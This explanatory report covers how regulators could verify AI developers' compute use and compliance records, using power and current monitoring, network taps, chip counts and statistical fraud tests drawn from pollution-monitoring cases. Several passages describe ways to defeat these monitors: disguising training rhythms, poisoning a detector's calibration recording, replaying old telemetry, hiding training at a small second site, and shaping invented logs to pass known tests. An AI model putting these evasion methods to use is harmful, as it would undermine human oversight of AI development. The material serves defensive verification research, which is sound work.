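Changes in a chip's power use over time can show what kind of work it is doing, even if the total is a poor measure of how much work it does. During training, a chip regularly pauses its data processing to update the model's weights, and its power use briefly dips. In a large data centre, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls at that rate.

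Researchers have looked for these patterns at different distances from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that the chips report about themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter for an entire data centre.

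| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the readings | The verifier | The developer | The verifier |
| Test material | 1,610 five-second recordings from one chip | 152 kinds of work, on nine types of chip | Simulated five-minute recordings |
| Main result | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | 98% accuracy | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms |
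| Result against the hardest disguise | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 43% detected | 27% of recordings detected, but 87% of runs caught within a day |

The disguises tested by Gargiulo and Kulp cut training speed by 28–69%. The most effective disguise in the data-centre simulation varied the amount of work between weight updates. It didn't slow the chips, but a small language model trained that way needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. It is unknown whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

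The simulated meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%. A billing meter that records electricity use every few minutes would miss the rhythm completely.

In the running example, a suitable meter could show how many days the cluster spent training. The declared run should have taken the whole cluster about 26 days at 40% utilisation. If the meter recorded a training rhythm on 60 days, the declaration could be true only if utilisation during training was about 17%. The verifier could test whether utilisation was that low by rerunning part of the training and timing it.

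The rhythm would not identify the model, though, or prove that the chips were training one, since running a large batch of evaluation questions can produce a similar cycle. A detector for one kind of training may also give a less clear result for another. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a check built only from Llama training detected the training of Qwen, another family of language models, but BERT, an older model, was a borderline case.

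### Checking for anything undeclared

A verifier can record a chip's supply current during each kind of declared work, then treat any other pattern as suspicious, without needing to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector learned only from inference and idle time, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

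The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate detectors on each of the invented developer's 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but a large installation would need a way to combine alarms before sending anyone to investigate. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, so an ordinary scientific calculation that wasn't declared would set it off too.

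The detector flags any window that looks more unusual than 95% of the windows in a calibration recording. This recording is the weak point, because the developer controls the chip while the verifier makes the recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 already in the recording, the detector stopped catching the best-hidden training and became less likely to raise false alarms. A verifier could easily have mistaken the lack of alarms for compliance.

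Kimpson recommends that someone watch the developer's chips while they produce the reference, and that the verifier later test the detector by running hidden training that the verifier knows about. Ordinary training is too easy a test, since the corrupted detector still caught more than 99% of it. The reference should also cover several days, because one made from a few minutes of inference led the detector to flag 29% of honest inference on other days.

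The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters, and nobody tried to tailor a disguise to its detector. A company serving many models would also have to declare and record far more kinds of work.

### Network taps

Network traffic could give the verifier more detail than power, because chips working on the same model have to exchange data. Baker and colleagues propose taps, devices that copy this data so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared work. In principle, this could identify the calculation itself, whereas a power meter records only a total. The developer and the verifier would both inspect the taps before installation.

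Nobody has yet shown that monitoring network traffic works at scale. Baker and colleagues list designing suitable taps and analysing their data as unsolved problems, and the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the volume of traffic inside a server may not distinguish training from inference, because both spread work across the server's chips. Counting how many chips work together is even less promising, because a developer could split a large job into smaller ones.

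*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash all traffic, and an auditor could later demand the matching data for a confidential check. This would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it would not reveal the work itself. The proposal does not cover the search for secret transmitters.

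### Counting chips

These measurements cover only chips that the verifier knows about. To find others, the verifier can compare the developer's inventory with records that other people wrote.

Sales records from the chip maker and its distributors show how many chips a company bought. If they list 12,000 chips and the developer declares 10,000, the other 2,000 could have added 0.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Those chips might also be spares, or have been broken or resold, so inspectors would have to match serial numbers to physical chips. Sales records are precise about direct purchases but miss chips a company obtained through an undisclosed intermediary.

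If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bill independently records the chip time it paid for. In the running example, the bill would show 21.6 million chip-hours. The declared work needs about 11.8 million at 40% utilisation, so the developer would have to explain the other 9.8 million. Companies do pay for reserved chips that sit idle, and the bill would not show whether that happened here. Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud companies might have to report suspected violations, since they can probably detect them sooner than an international verifier.

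Satellite images can reveal a large building with heavy cooling equipment and a new electricity connection, without the developer's cooperation. They give only a rough idea of the computing inside and can't distinguish one kind of chip or calculation from another. Baker and colleagues class them as a supplement to stronger methods.

Satellites are also least useful against small sites. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a developer might split reinforcement learning between two sites. A visible site would use about 95% of the computing to generate the model's attempts at tasks, which looks like inference, and a hidden site would use the other 5% to calculate the changes to the weights. If the invented developer's 10,000 chips were at the visible site, the hidden site would need only about 530 similar chips. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including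 cooling, the hidden site would use 0.8 megawatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary data centre.

The two sites would have to keep exchanging new weights and results. Slow connections would make this harder, and network taps at the known data centre could give a verifier a chance to notice the exchange. But the scheme would defeat a verifier that relied on power patterns to tell training from inference.

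### Inflated declarations

A developer could also close the gap by declaring work it never did. If it claimed 2.2 × 10^25 operations for inference instead of 0.8 × 10^25, the gap would disappear. The calculations in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assume that the declared work took place, so they cannot detect this kind of false report.

A verifier can test the claim against the number of tokens processed. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 0.8 × 10^25 operations would mean about 40 trillion tokens, and 2.2 × 10^25 would mean about 110 trillion. Customers' bills could show which total is closer, but they would not cover the developer's internal use, so the verifier would also need to recompute a random sample of the internal answers from committed records.

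Pointless work is harder to deal with. A developer could really process an extra 70 trillion tokens that nobody wanted, but this would leave the chips less time for hidden training. It gains more by declaring hidden work as something harmless, so the verifier has to check what the declared work was as well as how much there was. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly predicts that verifying only a model's total training operations or the balance between training and inference won't be enough.

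### Who controls the meter

Measurements from the chips are convenient, but the developer's software reads them and could replay an old recording of permitted work while the chips did something else. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would detect this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips with built-in meters for clock cycles or other activity, which would need on-chip attestation to be trustworthy.

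An external meter avoids this problem if the verifier owns it and can tell when someone has tampered with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator using probes on individual chips would probably need staff on site continuously. One meter for the whole building would be easier to guard, but batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm of training in the power draw. A data centre may install such batteries legitimately, because rapid swings in demand can cause trouble for the electricity grid. The verifier could add a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, since they would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

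The current probes work in a laboratory. Nobody has yet published a test of the whole-building method on a real data centre, and its developers say they lack the equipment to run one.

### Protecting trade secrets

A good enough meter can reveal more than the verifier needs to know. Researchers have recovered the architecture of AI models from the magnetic field around a chip's power supply, so a developer could reasonably object to a regulator storing detailed recordings. Network taps would be even more intrusive, because they could copy customers' data and the model's weights.

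A slower meter would help. Two readings a second may be enough to detect the rhythm of training, while the single-chip experiments recorded between 200,000 and 10 million readings a second. For the most sensitive data, Baker and colleagues propose small trusted clusters like the one Shavit suggested for repeating training segments. These clusters remain a proposal, but the UK AI Security Institute has tried a related approach, working with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations on protected hardware.

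### Responding to an unexplained gap

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier respond to a discrepancy with increasingly burdensome measures, beginning by asking the developer to explain it. The verifier could then open a focused investigation or require closer monitoring of a particular cluster. If doubt remained, it could demand a temporary pause in the cluster's work or impose a partial penalty.

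For the invented developer, the verifier might start with the job schedule for the days when the meter recorded training but the developer declared none. An honest developer should be able to show which experiments ran on those days and provide their data and saved weights. The verifier could then repeat parts of those experiments and subtract the operations they accounted for from the gap.

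## Statistical signs of manipulated records

Power meters and network taps must be installed at the data centre, but an auditor who has only the developer's files can still search them for patterns that real measurements rarely produce. Real readings vary by chance, and they rise and fall with other measurements. Both properties are hard to imitate across thousands of entries.

The best evidence on these tests comes from pollution monitoring. Factories and local officials have long had reasons to understate pollution, and satellites or other instruments have often measured the same air. Nobody appears to have published comparable evidence on AI developers.

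### Leading digits

In many collections of numbers, more begin with 1 than with any other digit. Hawkes Learning's statistics textbook traces this observation to the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who noticed in 1881 that the early pages of well-used books of logarithms were the most worn. Under the rule, now called Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Benford's law suits quantities that range over several powers of ten. A quantity that grows by a steady percentage has to double to get from 1 to 2 but needs to grow by only a ninth to get from 9 to 10, so it spends more time beginning with 1 than with 9. Chip utilisation is unsuitable, because readings around 40% will mostly begin with 3 or 4 even if they are honest. The number of tokens per AI agent session is a better candidate, since it can range from a few hundred to several million.

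The table compares the law with an invented log of 1,000 sessions.

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benford's law | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Session log | 25.0% | 18.0% | 13.0% | 10.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% |

A common way to measure the difference is the chi-squared statistic,

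χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where O is the number of sessions that begin with a digit, E is the number the law predicts, and Σ means adding up the results for all nine digits. Data that follow the law exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. This log scores 13.6 and passes. But a log of 10,000 sessions with exactly the same percentages would score 136 and fail badly. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, lists this sensitivity to sample size among the main weaknesses of the usual Benford tests. Few real data sets follow the law perfectly, so a large enough honest log will usually fail. An auditor should therefore compare the size of the deviation with that in similar logs known to be honest.

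De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, applied Benford's law to the Toxics Release Inventory, a US register of chemicals released by industrial plants. Plant employees measure and report the figures themselves (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023, *Validity and Self-Reported Data*). De Marchi and Hamilton also compared the reported air emissions with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's pollution monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings.

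De Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' reported figures for a chemical to follow Benford's law only if the first digits of the monitor readings became steadily rarer from 1 to 9. This reduced the risk of applying the law to unsuitable data. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid failed the test, and the researchers concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

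An inaccurate estimate may still be honest. A plant that rounds its figures or uses a crude formula could fail the same test, so Long and colleagues use "misreporting" for both fraud and error. A later Benford study, *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), found that the lead figures became more accurate after the agency changed its rules in 2001.

### Results just on the right side of a limit

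A limit gives people a reason to adjust results that narrowly miss it. In China, a day counted as a "blue-sky day" if a city's official air pollution index was 100 or lower. Between 2006 and 2010, a city received full marks for air quality in an annual government assessment if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days, and the assessment could affect officials' careers.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained confidential daily pollution figures for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They tested whether the number of days dropped suddenly as pollution crossed the blue-sky limit. The test estimates

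θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋,

where f₊ and f₋ are the densities of readings just above and just below the limit, meaning how closely the readings are packed there. If the distribution is smooth, θ is zero. A clearly negative value means that there are suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

The same test could apply to safety evaluations, with the sign reversed because higher scores are better. Suppose a regulator holds several hundred results for a test with a pass mark of 93%, with 30 scores in the percentage point just below the mark and 70 in the point just above it. A rough estimate of θ is ln(70/30), or 0.85, with a standard error of √(1/70 + 1/30), or 0.22. The estimate is almost four standard errors from zero, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The full test also allows for the slope of the distribution on each side, because honest scores might already be more common at 93.5%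 than at 92.5%.

In the Chinese data, 61 cities failed the test for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, and 50 passed. If every city had been honest, about six would have failed by chance. Ghanem and Zhang found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom kept a city from recording a blue-sky day. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, had already found a jump at the limit in the published index for 37 large cities. The extent of manipulation is harder to establish, but Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimated that Beijing manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year.

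Ghanem and Zhang tested pollutant concentrations instead of the published index because the index formula can itself create a jump. For sulphur dioxide, the formula changes at the limit of 100, which makes unmanipulated readings three times as dense just above the limit as just below it. An auditor of AI systems who tests a risk score that combines several measurements could mistake a jump created by the score's formula for manipulation.

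Honest effort can also push results below a limit. Some cities temporarily closed factories to gain blue-sky days. Ghanem and Zhang argue that such closures would move many days below the limit without producing a sudden jump right at the limit, because the weather prevents a city from controlling its pollution exactly.

That argument fails for training compute because a developer can lawfully avoid the EU's extra duties by stopping a run at 0.99 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. A jump there could therefore come from developers that count honestly. Safety scores suit the test better, since a developer can't choose them precisely, but developers that report the best of several genuine attempts would also produce a jump at the pass mark. An auditor would know that something had distorted the results, but not whether anyone had falsified a score.

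The test also misses some falsification. For example, a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading would shift the whole distribution without creating a jump.

### Readings that are too steady

People who invent measurements often make them too regular. To test for this, an auditor can compare the variance of n results, s², with the variance that chance alone should produce, σ², using the ratio

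(n − 1)s² / σ².

Suppose a developer runs a safety test every week on 400 fresh requests. If the model refuses 90% of such requests in the long run, the weekly scores should have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If 20 scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the chi-square statistic for their variance is 19 × 0.25 / 2.25, or about 2.1. Honest scores would produce a value below 10 only about 5% of the time, and almost never one as low as 2.1.

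However, an honest developer could get the same result by running the same 400 requests every week with the model set to always give its most likely answer. The auditor has to know how the developer ran the test before deciding how much the scores should vary.

According to a Chinese government case report (2016), provincial staff noticed that the ammonia readings from a Fujian food company's automatic wastewater monitor would jump, stay almost flat for a while, and then jump again. They suspected tampering and made a surprise visit. They found that someone had moved the sampling tube from the wastewater outlet to a mineral water bottle, so the monitor was repeatedly measuring the same sample. The authorities proposed a fine of 50,000 yuan and referred the case to the police.

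The monitor was probably measuring the water in the bottle accurately. A broken sensor can also produce a flat line, so the inspectors needed to see the bottle to know what had caused this one.

### Repeated blocks

Someone who needs a month of plausible readings may copy an earlier month. An auditor can search for this by hashing every block of a fixed length and looking for matching hashes. It is hard to decide how long a match must be before chance can't explain it.

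If each reading is independent and has m equally likely values, the expected number of chance matches between blocks of k readings in a log of n readings is about

(n² / 2) × m⁻ᵏ.

One of the invented developer's chips produces 129,600 readings over 90 days, at one a minute. Suppose each reading is equally likely to take any of ten values. The log should then contain about one pair of identical 10-minute stretches by chance, but the probability that it contains a pair of identical 20-minute stretches is less than one in 10 billion.

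Honest logs can also contain repeated stretches, because chip readings aren't independent. An idle chip logs 0% utilization for hours, and a repetitive job may produce similar readings every time it runs. The auditor would have to ignore constant stretches and use honest logs to set the minimum length for a suspicious match. A collector that accidentally receives the same data twice will also create a copy, but the copied lines should have their original timestamps. Duplicate searches also work on documents, such as the Delve reports alleged to be nearly identical.

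### Gaps in the wrong places

Under the Chinese rules in force before the national monitoring reform of 2012–2014, a city needed only 12 valid hours of readings to calculate a day's average particle pollution. Ghanem and Zhang note that officials could discard high-pollution hours by blaming faulty equipment. If the air contained 120 micrograms of particles per cubic metre for half the day and 180 for the other half, the true average would be 150. By discarding the worse half, the city could report 120 using only accurate readings.

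An auditor can compare how often readings are missing in bad periods and in ordinary ones. The auditor needs another source, such as a neighbouring monitor, to tell how bad a period was, because the missing readings can't show it.

Suppose a developer's chip log covers 2,160 hours, and the building's electricity meter shows unusually heavy use in 160 of them. The log is missing readings for 24 of the 160 heavy-use hours (15%), but for only 40 of the other 2,000 (2%). If the 64 missing hours had fallen at random, only about five would have been heavy-use hours.

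Heavy use might have crashed the logging program. The auditor could check whether it also failed during heavy work that the developer had no reason to hide.

### Measurements that should agree

Two instruments that measure related things should rise and fall together. The usual measure of this is the correlation coefficient,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x and y are the two sets of readings and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. It is 1 if the readings lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if they have no linear relationship. The table shows five days of electricity use at an invented data centre and three possible logs of average chip utilisation.

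| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Correlation with electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (megawatts) | 9 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 10 | |
| Honest log | 25% | 38% | 52% | 46% | 30% | 0.997 |
| Invented readings | 12% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 12% | 0.22 |
| Honest readings multiplied by 0.3 | 7.5% | 11.4% | 15.6% | 13.8% | 9.0% | 0.997 |

An auditor can use correlation to detect invented readings but not scaled ones, because multiplying every reading by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. To detect scaling, the auditor also has to compare the sizes of the readings, or how much they change when conditions change.

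*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared changes in the sulphur dioxide readings from coal power plants with changes in satellite measurements. From July 2014, Chinese coal plants had to meet stricter limits on sulphur dioxide. Automatic monitors in their smokestacks reported hourly readings to public websites, and a NASA satellite measured sulphur dioxide in the air above. The researchers collected monitor readings for 256 plants in four provinces. They compared 35 of the more isolated plants with the satellite data, each of which accounted for at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres.

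| Plants compared | Change at the smokestack monitors | Change in the satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 isolated plants | −36.8% | −18.3% |
| Those with a new limit of 200 mg per cubic metre | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Those with a new limit of 50 mg per cubic metre | −51% | Close to zero |

(These are logarithmic changes, which overstate large falls. The 51% corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 40%.)

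The two columns need not match exactly, because the satellite also picked up sulphur dioxide from other sources and the monitors measured its concentration in the smoke rather than the total amount released. But both differences applied under both limits, and the isolated plants accounted for about the same share of local capacity in both groups. So neither difference easily explains why the satellite recorded a clear improvement under the looser limit and none under the stricter one.

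The result does not prove that plants falsified their readings. Just after the deadline, plants under the stricter limit reported meeting it only about half the time, which would be odd if they were all adjusting their figures to pass. Karplus and colleagues do not accuse any particular plant, and they call for closer scrutiny of the data.

### What happened when China automated its monitors

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) used a change in the reporting system to measure falsification more directly. Before the reform, local environmental bureaus collected air-quality readings and submitted them without validation. The reform sent the readings to the central government in real time but didn't change the equipment or method for measuring PM10.

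The researchers compared readings from 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city's switch. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or about 35% of the average after the switch. Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly got dirtier. Among 74 cities with enough data for separate estimates, 33 had a statistically significant increase.

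The reform also made it possible to check several of the tests described above. After the switch, the standard deviation of monthly PM10 readings was about 42% higher, and the readings matched the satellite data more closely. The researchers found no bunching at the official limits. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. These smaller changes fit the incentives, because PM10 determined a city's index on more than 90% of days.

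The new system gave the central government better ways to catch cheating. It raises an alert when readings from nearby stations conflict, and a city now needs 20 hours of valid data instead of 12 to calculate a daily average.

But people can still tamper with the sensor in an automated system. *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (Caixin Global, 2017) reports that police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an in October 2016 for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. In a 2024 case published by the environment bureau of Fushun, a city in north-eastern China, a company had hired a contractor to maintain its nitrogen monitor, and one of the contractor's employees put the monitor's sampling tube into a plastic bottle.

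Tampering is still common enough to draw the attention of China's national authorities. Global Times' *Ministry releases 4 typical crime cases* reports that in June 2026 the police ministry described a drug factory in Chongqing whose wastewater manager interfered with automatic monitors, with the tacit approval of company officials, while the factory discharged pollution nearly 12 times over the limit. Another of the ministry's cases involved chips that hid vehicles' true emissions during exhaust tests. In November, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) reported that police in Fujian had taken action against eight suspects accused of altering data from cars' on-board diagnostic systems so that failing vehicles would pass inspection.

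Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) reports that China's environment minister said in September that fraud by monitoring agencies was still a serious problem. A new environmental code, in force since 15 August, bans fabricating records, swapping samples and altering monitoring conditions. Regulators that require attested loggers from AI developers should expect a similar shift from editing the log to interfering with whatever supplies its readings.

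### How many alarms are right

Even a good test can raise mostly false alarms if few files are manipulated. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 files, 20 of which are manipulated, and the test catches 80% of the manipulated files but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 16 manipulated files and 49 unmanipulated ones, so about 75% of the flags would be false alarms.

- Of the 20 manipulated files, the test flags 16 and misses 4.
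- Of the 980 honest files, it flags 49.

The auditor receives 65 alarms, and only 16 of them, or 25%, are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25.

The figure depends heavily on how common manipulation is, which for AI developers nobody knows.

| Manipulated files | Alarms per 1,000 files | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
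| 0.5% | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| 2% | 65 | 16 | 25% |
| 10% | 125 | 80 | 64% |

A flag therefore does not prove manipulation, but it helps verifiers choose which files to inspect. In the 2% example, inspecting the 65 flagged files would uncover 16 of the 20 manipulated ones, whereas inspecting 65 files at random would uncover about one.

Running more tests can raise or lower the number of false alarms, depending on how the auditor combines the results. If an auditor ran six independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and failed any file that was flagged at least once, about 26% of honest files would fail. If the auditor instead ran a second test with the same error rates on only the 65 flagged files, about 13 manipulated files and two or three honest ones would still be flagged. But this assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. A broken sensor could produce readings that are both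 too steady and inconsistent with another instrument's, so an honest file might easily fail both tests.

Jiangsu, a province in eastern China, turns automated alerts into lists of leads under its trial rules for analysing environmental monitoring data. Officials sort and handle these leads by category. Experts review each proposed alert rule before the province tries it out, and officials later assess how effective and precise it has been.

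### AI models as auditors

A regulator might use an AI model to look for problems in a file that no formula covers. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tested this on dossiers about computer networks where AI agents had changed the settings of several routers, the devices that direct network traffic. Each dossier contained the routers' responses to a fixed list of queries, and a verifier had to decide whether they showed that the change had worked.

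The researchers started with six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each. Each altered version had one visible defect:

- a snapshot that was out of date;
- output attributed to a command that was not on the agreed list;
- an observation that a later one contradicted;
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a router.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every dossier three times. The researchers hid the labels, shuffled the order and kept each judgement separate. Both models accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones. A simple rule checker, which the researchers had written for these four defects and finalised in advance, classified all 30 correctly.

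The models gave the same verdict on every dossier all three times, repeating the same errors. An auditor could mistake this consistency for reliability.

The rule checker had an easy task because its authors knew which four kinds of defect to look for, and it would probably miss a fifth. The study also covered only six tasks and two fairly small models, so a stronger model might do better. Readers in the Hearsay study caught some false logs, though they also flagged honest ones. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from adding a model to their system's fixed checks. In another of their experiments, a check of the evidence's content alone accepted all 27 dossiers with records that were out of date, substituted or from the wrong router, while fixed checks on where and when each record originated rejected them all.

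An automated compliance system should check for every known defect with a fixed rule that a model cannot overrule. A model might still suggest new checks, but someone should test it on planted defects before counting its approval as evidence.

### Developers that know the tests

All these tests could apply to some AI records, but a developer that knows which tests to expect can weaken each of them.

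| Test | AI records it could suit | An innocent reason for a flag | How a developer's knowledge weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading digits | Tokens per session, operations per job | The numbers cover a narrow range | Invented numbers can follow the law |
| Bunching | Safety scores near a pass mark | A scoring formula creates the jump | A uniform shift leaves no jump |
| Low variation | Repeated test scores, chip readings | Identical questions, a stuck sensor | Invented readings can include random variation |
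| Repeated blocks | Chip logs, written reports | Data sent twice, shared templates | Small changes break exact matches |
| Gaps | Chip and agent logs | Heavy work crashes the logger | Extra gaps in harmless periods hide the pattern |
| Correlation | Chip utilisation and electricity use | A faulty meter, new equipment | The developer can fit its log to a record it has already seen |

Researchers have seriously tested only the last approach on AI hardware, in experiments that compare declared work with power use or supply current. No published trial appears to have applied the digit, bunching or gap tests to an AI developer's compliance records. The bunching test also needs hundreds of results, and a developer may train only a few large models a year, so it would work better on safety scores that a regulator has collected from many companies.

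The tests would be harder to defeat if developers had to commit to their records early. Ghanem and Zhang thought it unlikely that cities could avoid leaving a jump at the limit, because they had to report every day without knowing the rest of the decade's readings. A developer that publishes a cryptographic commitment to its log every night similarly can't wait until day 90, run the auditor's tests on the whole file and smooth out the suspicious parts.

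Keeping some tests secret also helps, as it does with training transcripts, but developers gradually learn about the tests from the questions they receive. Comparison with an independent record stays effective longer, because a developer that must commit to its records first has to match readings it doesn't know.

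## Inspections, auditor independence, insiders and penalties

Each check described so far has some chance of catching a dishonest developer. Whether that chance is enough to deter the developer depends on what it would lose if caught.

### When falsifying pays

Suppose a developer gains G by falsifying a record, verifiers catch it with probability p, and getting caught costs it L. If it keeps the gain in either case, falsifying loses money on average when

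p × L > G, or equivalently p > G / L.

In the EU, L includes a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table assumes that falsified safety results would let a developer release a model early and earn an extra €50 million, and that the fine is its only loss.

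| Annual turnover | Largest possible fine | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million | No chance is high enough |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 83% |
| €5 billion | €150 million | 33% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 8.3% |

If a company's turnover is below about €1.7 billion, the maximum fine is less than the €50 million gain from this falsification, so the fine alone can't deter it. But a company that small might not gain that much from a false record, and a large one might gain far more. If the early release were worth €500 million to the largest company in the table, the chance of detection would have to exceed 83% for the fine to deter falsification.

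The fines in the table are also maximums. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. If it imposed a third of the maximum on the largest company, the required chance would rise from 8.3% to 25%.

For small developers, taking away the gain matters more than the fine. The AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw a model. If the developer lost the €50 million gain and also paid the fine, the condition would become p > G / (L + G), and the smallest company in the table would have reason to comply once the chance of detection passed 77%.

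The calculation treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the person who falsifies a record may be a manager who stands to earn a bonus and won't pay any of the fine. Personal penalties may deter such people more effectively. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison over the defeat device.

### Inspections at unpredictable times

A regulator can't be everywhere at once, so the timing of its visits affects p. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with a limited budget faces a party that wants to break a rule while the inspector is elsewhere.

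Suppose the invented developer wants to run an altered logger for one month, and a visit during that month would certainly expose it. If the regulator always visits in June, the developer can run it in any of the other eleven months. If the regulator instead picks one month at random, the chance of a visit in any given month is 1 in 12, or 8.3%, which is the break-even point for the company with a turnover of €20 billion. Visits in two different random months would double the chance to 16.7%.

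If the regulator makes a fixed number of visits each year and has used them up by March, the developer knows it won't be inspected again until January. The regulator can avoid this by making a separate random draw each month, with a 1 in 6 chance of a visit. That still averages two visits a year, but the developer can't use earlier visits to predict later ones. The drawback is that about 11% of years will have no visit at all.

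The theory also predicts that larger fines won't reduce falsification if the regulator decides each month whether a visit is worth the money. Suppose a visit costs €100,000 and prevents €2 million of harm if the developer is falsifying its records. The regulator will visit only if it thinks there is at least a 5% chance of that. A developer that expects no visits will falsify, and one that expects a visit every month will not, so the regulator and developer reach a stable pattern only when the developer falsifies in about 5% of months. With a larger fine, that figure stays the same and the regulator visits less often.

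The regulator can do better by committing publicly to a rate of visits somewhat above G / L while keeping the dates secret. The developer's best response is then to comply. The commitment may be hard to keep, because if it works, inspectors will find no violations and there will be pressure to cut their budget. A law that fixes the rate would make the commitment easier to keep.

### The Gujarat experiment

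*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The experiment combined a published rate of unannounced visits with a change in who chose and paid the auditors. Plants in Gujarat that are likely to cause heavy pollution must submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant normally hired and paid its own auditor.

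This system's rules already included several safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. The researchers inferred that auditors were often skipping some required measurements.

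The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the percentage, but nobody knew which plants would get a visit.
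- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants under the old rules. Auditors at those plants had reported only 7% of readings for particles in chimney smoke as above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat measurements were above it. The auditors' false readings were concentrated just under the limit, as the next table shows.

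| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

The repeat measurements showed no such bunching, so the plants were not simply cleaning their smoke just enough to pass.

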